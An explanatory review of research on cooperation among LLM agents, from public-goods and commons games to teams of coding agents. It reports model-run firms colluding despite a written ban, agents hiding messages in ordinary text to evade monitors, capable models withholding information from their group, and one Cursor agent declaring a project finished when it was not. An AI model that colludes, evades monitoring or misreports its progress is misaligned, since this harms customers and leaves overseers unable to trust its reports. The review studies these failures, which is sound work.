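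People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much (18.7) and GPT-4o contributed 13.7, but both models mostly rewarded and punished little. OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, contributed less. The smallest, o1-mini, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases.

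Giving agents the power to punish doesn't reliably make them contribute more. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' contributions, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, although punishment is meant to discourage low contributions.

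Models also avoid punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside program found by trial and error. The program's rule was to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. One group of agents instead required everyone to contribute at least 1% of their wealth and described an adjustment that would happen "automatically", though nothing in the simulation could carry it out.

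### Silly rules

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found that adding a pointless rule can help agents get better at enforcing a useful one.

Twelve agents learned by reinforcement learning, eight at a time, to gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

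In one version of the game, an agent that eats the poisonous berry appears in a different colour to the other agents, who can fire a beam at it. The offender then loses 35 points and the shooter gains a net 15. If the beam hits an innocent agent, the shooter loses 20 points and the victim loses 35. In another version, eating berries of one harmless colour is also taboo and carries the same penalty.

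Agents with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with the useful taboo did, and those with both taboos learned faster and spent less time poisoned throughout. The second taboo created more offences, which gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to shooting at innocent agents, but none with both taboos did.

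Each successful punishment for breaking the pointless taboo leaves the group 20 points worse off overall. Groups with both taboos earned more in total only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues also supplied the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for enforcing them, which removes the second dilemma. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but leaves open who would provide the reward.

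*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives another reason for silly rules. Serious offences may be so rare that a newcomer can't tell whether the group would punish one. If the group also enforces trivial rules, the newcomer can find out with little loss. Enforcing trivial rules therefore makes the group as a whole more legible, which should matter most in open populations, where many agents are newcomers.

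### Contracts, fines and written bans

A designer can also change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It used four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The table shows the average result on a scale from 0% (nobody cooperates) to 100% (everybody does).

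| Mechanism | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation, with a longer record | As below, but the record also covers the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners and see each new partner's record | 32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
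| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Stronger models therefore cooperated less by default in this test, as in the one with o1-mini.

Of the mechanisms, reputation best fits a population of strangers, but it did worst. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Contracts and mediation did much better, but contracts require someone to enforce the payments, and mediation requires a mediator everyone trusts.

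Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so these mechanisms turn the dilemma into a coordination problem in which agents can still settle on the bad outcome. When the researchers simulated competition between models, with users switching to whichever earned more, cooperation rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts.

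A written ban takes much less effort than any of these, but it may not work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had two model-run firms choose how much to produce of two goods, whose prices fall as output rises. Left alone, the firms often divided the market so that each dominated one good, and this collusion was severe in half of the 90 runs. Adding a ban on collusion to the firms' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

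In the third version, a program checked the public market data and moved offenders from a warning to a fine to suspension, and firms that reformed could regain their standing. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Milder collusion remained, since the average score fell only from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale where 2 is moderate and 4 is severe. The firms also received a notice about their status every round, so some of the effect may have come from these reminders. There were only two firms, and they couldn't leave or change their names.

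In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents on a GovSim lake propose laws for themselves as short computer programs. If a majority approved a law, the simulation carried it out automatically, so the agents spent no resources on enforcement. Each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive. Rehm tested eight models, five times each.

When the lake could feed everyone, the share of runs that lasted the full 12 rounds without an agent starving rose from 52.5% without self-made laws to 75% with them. The difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could support only four agents, the success rate rose only from zero to 2.5% with self-made laws.

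The agents proposed laws that would have expelled a member in time to save the rest, but they rejected nearly all of them. The ballot's wording strongly affected the vote. One such law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A stock of 100 tons in a common treasury raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents could then feed everyone without expelling anyone. Rules made by users seem to work better when the community has spare resources.

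### Hundreds of strangers

Open populations may have far more than five members, and agents may never learn who did what. Willis and colleagues studied this case by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as computer code, half to serve the group and half to serve the user. Each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, and none could punish another.

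The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had scored higher. In a game with a shared resource, groups of four reached 91% of the best possible result, and groups of 64 reached 15%. In a game about contributing to a common pool, the figures were 65% and 4%. Selfish strategies took over in the large groups, as expected from the lake example. Competition between users had the opposite effect in *CoopEval*, where mechanisms made cooperation advantageous. Market pressure may therefore strengthen good institutions and make their absence more harmful.

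The strategies were fixed, the choices were all-or-nothing and the models were small, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a more realistic simulated market, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question and negotiate with the businesses' agents, and pay. Researchers can use it to measure how much customers and businesses gain and how easily one agent can manipulate another. The commons games leave out this kind of manipulation, in which a trader misleads its partner without breaking any market rule.

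### Proposals for identity, markets and law

Most proposed institutions are meant to restore the conditions that Ostrom's communities had. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) starts with membership. It describes *identity binding*, which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, so a shop could deal with an anonymous agent as long as somebody could trace its owner after a fraud. An agent could also carry an ID containing information about it, including certificates about how it behaves.

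*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme with three functions. The first is to establish agents' identity. The second is to shape how agents interact, for instance by letting them make binding commitments. The third is to detect and repair harm by reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a narrower tool for cases like the Hugging Face attack. The victim would send the company responsible a record of what the agent did, and the company would find the run that produced the record and could stop that run.

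Tomašev and colleagues propose designing the market itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other, with controls on how far events inside can affect the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds *circuit breakers*, automatic brakes that respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group of agents hoarding a resource. The first step might be to raise fees or slow down the agents involved, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity. These brakes can take effect before anyone knows who is at fault, which is useful when identification is slow, but they also stop innocent agents.

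The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes risks more than it proposes designs. It distinguishes *miscoordination*, where agents with compatible aims fail to coordinate their actions, from *conflict* and *collusion*. A robotaxi standoff is miscoordination, which a better convention could fix. An emptied lake is the result of conflicting interests. Colluding firms coordinate very well, but at their customers' expense.

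The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both papers on silly rules, separates what counts as wrong from who punishes it. One institution can decide what is wrong while the population handles punishment. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, and private people enforced them. The colour change in the berry game also identified what counted as wrong. *Deliberative Curation* includes a software version of the lawspeaker, a service that agents can query for the current rules and their own standing. Agents, including new copies, can then look up a rule from the start instead of inferring it from watching others.

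### Objections to stronger institutions

Whoever runs the identity register or the circuit breaker gains power over everyone who depends on it. A company in that position could slow down a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure. Borah's kings illustrate the risk of giving one agent that much control. Rehm also tested a single agent that could pass laws without a vote. Every expulsion it proposed took effect, yet only 15% of runs succeeded, a rate that could not be reliably distinguished from the 2.5% under majority voting.

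Fixed rules can also outlast the conditions they suit. A limit of 10 tons per agent is exactly right for five agents on a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. If the lake later holds only 56 tons, five agents who obey the limit take 50 and leave only 6 to regrow. The communities Ostrom studied could change their own rules, which is harder when the rules are part of software that many companies use.

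Agents may learn to avoid whatever a monitor measures. The fines in the market experiment depended on signs of collusion in public data, and colluding firms could look for a pattern that the program doesn't check. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text, or signal through prices and quantities. Linking agents to their owners doesn't prevent this, but it lets the authorities fine the owners if they detect it.

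It can also be hard to say which cooperation deserves protection. Fishermen who agree to catch less preserve a lake's fish stock, while firms that agree to sell less form a cartel. The two agreements look much the same to the agents involved, since each agent gives up a short-term gain and trusts the others to do the same. The agreements differ in how they affect people outside the group. Agents that write and enforce their own rules have no reason to consider those effects, so someone outside the group must take them into account.

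### What is in force in 2026

Very little of this is law. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covered the whole process by which a person grants an agent authority and revokes it.

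In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* still described Chan's infrastructure as an academic proposal. Some of its parts already exist for other purposes. The paper also reviews work by South and colleagues, who extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards for logging in and granting access online, so that an agent can carry its own credentials. They also translate a user's plain-language permissions into settings that an auditor can check.

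## Teams of AI agents working on one codebase

Unlike the users of a commons, AI agents that build software together usually have the same goal, but they still get in each other's way. Two agents may write the same function, or one may overwrite another's changes to a file. A single typo can stop the program from building, which holds up the other agents. A hard task may stay undone because every agent picks an easier one.

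### Two agents and one line of code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents rewriting the same line of code, which sorts a list. Agent A has to make the sorting ignore capitalization, and agent B has to let users sort in descending order. Each version works on its own, but if the agents share one copy of the file, whichever saves last erases the other's work, even though a single line could do both jobs.

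A *lock* reserves a file or task for one agent. The agent that arrives first gets it, as at an all-way stop. If A takes the lock, B waits until A releases it, then adds the descending option to A's version. But if A crashes while holding the lock, B could wait forever.

A *task list* records who is doing what. A planner that sees two conflicting tasks, A and B, can give both to one agent or schedule B after A, much as an intersection manager reserves space for cars. Agents can also claim tasks from the list themselves. This keeps two agents from doing the same task, but agents that separately claim A and B would still make conflicting changes.

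A *branch* is a separate copy of the code. Agents A and B work at the same time, each on its own branch, and then merge their branches, usually with a tool called Git. Git automatically combines changes to different lines and reports a conflict when both agents have changed the same line. Someone has to resolve the conflict after both agents have finished their work.

*Tests* are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. If the merge keeps only B's line, the test for A's feature fails, and an agent can repair the code. A team of coding agents can therefore tolerate far more collisions than traffic can, because a car crash can't be undone this way.

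Git can merge two agents' changes without reporting a conflict even when the combined program fails. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a plain list, while another writes code in a different file that expects the function to return a table of labelled values. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find such failures. According to Mediratta and colleagues, the paper found that two agents working in parallel interfered with each other in most of its tasks.

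### Cursor's move from equals to planners

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes experiments with large agent teams at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. The agents began as equals. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, and was supposed to hold a lock while updating it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents also forgot to release the lock, failed while holding it, or changed the file without it.

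Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project didn't progress.

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several versions that failed. In the first, a planner wrote a full plan, a lead agent carried it out with workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then combined planning and leadership in one agent, which had too much to do. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and said the project was finished when it wasn't.

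In the final design, a root planner creates tasks but writes no code. It hands any part of the project that is too large to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task.

Teams of planners and workers, with hundreds of workers active at once, ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. At the peak they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lines and commits measure activity better than quality. Lin acknowledges that the design of an early version was unfit to grow into a full browser.

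Cursor also removed some central control. It had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, but hundreds of workers ended up queueing for it. When every commit had to be free of errors, one small mistake halted the whole team, and many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's changes. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a clean-up pass before release.

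The company changed both the agents' roles and their instructions, and it reported no side-by-side tests, so its account can't show how much of the later success came from the hierarchy. The account is still good evidence of how particular designs fail.

### A compiler built with lock files

Anthropic's February 2026 experiment used locks and had no planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

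Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent picked another task without waiting. Each task therefore had its own lock, whereas Cursor's agents had all needed the same lock, even for unrelated tasks. Since the teams were of similar size, this difference in locking probably explains much of the difference in results, though the teams also used different models.

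While hundreds of tests were failing, they largely served as a task list, since each agent could pick a different one. The kernel was harder because it was one enormous task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this with a new test rather than by adding a planner. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in the randomly chosen files, so agents could look for different bugs in different files.

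Although no agent directed the others, a person did part of a planner's job. Carlini found a way to divide the kernel and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on new code.

The finished compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but the code it produces runs less efficiently than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. The agents also failed to write one component needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, so their compiler calls GCC for that step. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

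### A thousand equal agents

In September 2026, Microsoft researchers reported a much larger team of equals (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Agensh*), whose agents coordinate mostly through traces they leave in the shared work. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a term first used for the way termites respond to what other termites have already built.

Each agent reads the current code and a shared board, then posts a claim on the part it will build. It builds and checks that part, merges it, and posts a short summary of what it changed, why, and the evidence that the change works. Agents also post facts they have confirmed and approaches that have failed, so that others don't repeat the work. If two claims overlap, the agents resolve the conflict by direct message.

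Every agent got the same instructions apart from its name. Those instructions set out the work cycle, the types of note and when to send a message. Much of the coordination therefore came from explicit rules, even though nobody assigned the tasks.

The agents had six hours to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. All used GPT-5.6-sol and had no internet access. Across five very difficult programs, a single agent's version passed 19.3% of the hidden tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

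The team of 128 used more than 100 times as much agent time as the single agent to pass about 50% more tests. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 took roughly seven times as much agent time and added four percentage points. Larger teams also reached a given score sooner, so the extra agent time may be worthwhile for somebody with a deadline.

The agents developed conventions that weren't in their instructions. In the team of 128 working on pandoc, two agents agreed that an author would test a branch and then send it to a partner to check and merge, and other agents later reused the procedure. In the team of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging. A worker could contact a few of them, choose the first valid reply and cancel the other requests, which avoids the queue that formed at Cursor's single integrator. Zhan and colleagues give examples of these conventions but didn't measure how much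 they improved the program or run a team with a planner for comparison.

### Team structures on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures while keeping the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

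Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without checking them. Decentralised agents debated each other. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the results. The table gives each team's change in success relative to a single agent, so +81% means a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Success of one agent | Independent | Decentralised | Central |
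|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can study a company's filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and the team used up its budget on messages.

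On software repairs, the central teams' success rate was less than two percentage points below the single agent's. Each combination of model and team attempted only 20 repairs, so the difference could easily be chance. A repair is also a small job with little work to divide, so these results are a poor guide to how hundreds of agents should build a browser.

Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination errors caused. With a single agent as 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 4.4 for central ones. Failure rates differed much less, averaging 63% for independent teams, 54% for central teams, 53% for single agents and 52% for decentralised teams. Checking by an orchestrator seems to limit the spread of mistakes, but across these tasks it produced no better results than debate.

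Extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is the best-supported finding, and it held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on two benchmarks, one of them the software repair benchmark. The peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

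*Agensh* doesn't contradict these results, because it tested teams under a different constraint. Kim and colleagues fixed the total budget, so each extra agent left less for the others, whereas Zhan and colleagues fixed the time and gave each extra agent its own budget. Zhan and colleagues' single agent also passed far fewer than 45% of the tests. A single agent can therefore be the best use of limited computing even when a large team would get more done by a deadline.

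### How separate requests collide

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), an early classification by Cemri and colleagues, sorted 14 types of failure into three groups: flawed specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking. Later experiments looked at the second group more closely by giving two agents separate changes to make to the same program.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent built one of two features for the same codebase. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both. In a smaller experiment, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

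Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't make success more likely. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. The researchers manually traced the causes of 50 failures. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked without accounting for the partner's code. In another 32%, an agent failed to keep a commitment. The remaining 26% were caused by poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

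By November 2026 the messages were better, but agents still used them badly. Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents two requests that either required incompatible edits to the same code or depended on a shared interface (the form in which two parts of a program exchange data). The table shows how often the combined code satisfied both requests. It also shows the cost for the incompatible edits, relative to the cost of giving both requests to one agent.

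| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| An orchestrator delegates to two agents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

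Most conversations were about the right part of the code, and more than half ended in a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter of all messages before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a good design, but then each agent left the merging to the other, much as two robotaxis in a standoff each wait for the other to move.

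Agents did much better when each also saw its partner's request. They then usually decided who owned the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. But using two agents this way cost far more than giving one agent both requests, and in 15% of conversations one agent did all the work.

Leaving more traces could also backfire. When agents took turns, showing them the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs in which one overwrote another's work from 15% to 30%. Judging from the logs, agents often seem to have mistaken their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task. A record of edits can mislead agents if it omits the reasons for them. The notes in *Agensh* include the idea behind each change, which might prevent this, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test that separately.

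Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to collide, so their figures don't measure how often agents collide in ordinary work. The effect also occurred with models other than Claude. Six combinations of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and coding tools averaged 60% on the incompatible edits with one agent and 19% with two that were unaware of each other.

### When a planner helps

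A planner helps most when several tasks depend on one decision. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares planning the order of work in advance with warning agents once their edits conflict. Agents succeeded in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a plan. The plan eliminated merge conflicts, while warnings reduced them only from 13 to 12 because each warning came after both agents had started writing.

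The paper also tested live agents on a change to an interface. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5-Codex always succeeded with a plan and never without one, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time with a plan. The paper introduces both the planner and the benchmark, so these scenarios may favor the planner.

Equal agents do well when the work splits into many pieces and each agent can check its own piece. The agents on Carlini's compiler team could work on separate failing tests, and the Microsoft agents could compare their results at any time with the program they were copying. The compiler team stalled on the kernel, which did not split this way, until Carlini created a way to divide the work. A planner can also assign the hard tasks that Cursor's equal agents avoided.

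In a large company, thousands of programmers may each give their own agent a task, and a planner must see these tasks before it can arrange them. Mediratta and colleagues argue that neither a central planner nor turn-taking is practical at that scale. This is true if every agent has to wait for every other, but only agents whose tasks touch the same code need to take turns. A planner that could spot overlaps early could let the other agents work without waiting.

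### Do better models need less hierarchy?

Some central roles have become unnecessary. Cursor dropped its integrator because workers could already resolve conflicts, and its judge because agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well. Cursor's 20 equal agents made little progress, while the Microsoft team later ran 1,024 agents with a newer model. But the Microsoft agents also had a board without a lock and a working program to check against, so the newer model may not explain the difference.

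Comparisons between models give little sign that better coders coordinate better. Among the combinations of open-weight model and coding tool, GLM 5.3 Flash with Claude Code did best alone on the incompatible edits, solving 71%, but two of its agents working in parallel solved only 16%. With Codex, the same model solved fewer alone (60%) but more in parallel (25%).

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* found a larger reversal among older models told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and small rewards for sharing information helped the models that had withheld it.

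A team's orchestrator need not be its strongest model. Kim and colleagues found that in web research, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%.

Better models may reduce the need for hierarchy mainly by reducing the need for teams. As single agents improve, they pass the 45% mark on more tasks, and one agent is then the better choice for those tasks unless time is short. None of these experiments tested successive generations of models on the same large project both with and without a planner, so it is unclear whether teams without a planner are catching up with teams that have one.
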